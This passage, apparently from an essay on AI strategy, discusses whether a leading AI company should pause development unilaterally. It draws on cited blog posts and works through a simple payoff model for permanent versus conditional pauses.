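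A careful company also needs a long enough lead for Plan C to work. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the blogger Decker (2026) argues that if leading companies paused now, trailing ones would catch up and companies would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use for safety when it matters. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a month is at most a twelfth of that time.

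A short lead also weakens the case for stopping alone. If the leader is a month ahead and stops, its rivals reach the same point a month later. Most of the value of stopping would have to come from how others responded, such as a government passing a law because the leading developer had given up billions in revenue to warn it. Mowshowitz thinks resignations and public warnings clearly draw attention, and he expects reasonable versions of them to help Plan C on balance. But he agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well not happen and that people need to prepare for that.

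The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes something between the two plans. One company would stop improving its models' capabilities, move the staff to safety work and products, and invite others to join. If they didn't, it would resume training. Suppose everyone is now building and getting 1, and others follow a company that stops with probability q. Stopping for good is worth 3q on average, so it beats building only if q is more than a third. If a temporary pause that nobody joins costs the company just 0.2, the pause is worth it when

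3q + 0.8(1 − q) > 1, or q > 1/11

A chance of about 9% would be enough. This makes a conditional pause much easier to justify than a permanent stop, provided the payoff to the company's rivals for building alone is 2. If it is 4, they would welcome the pause and keep building.

Irving warns that such a plan requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which they aren't used to doing. A rival might announce a pause but keep running small experiments, and managers who wanted to resume would call this cheating. The company could reduce the problem by publishing its conditions first. For example, it might say that it will resume after 90 days unless embedded evaluators at two named rivals confirm that those rivals have stopped their largest training runs. The rivals would then know exactly what they had to do, and the company couldn't easily change its conditions later.
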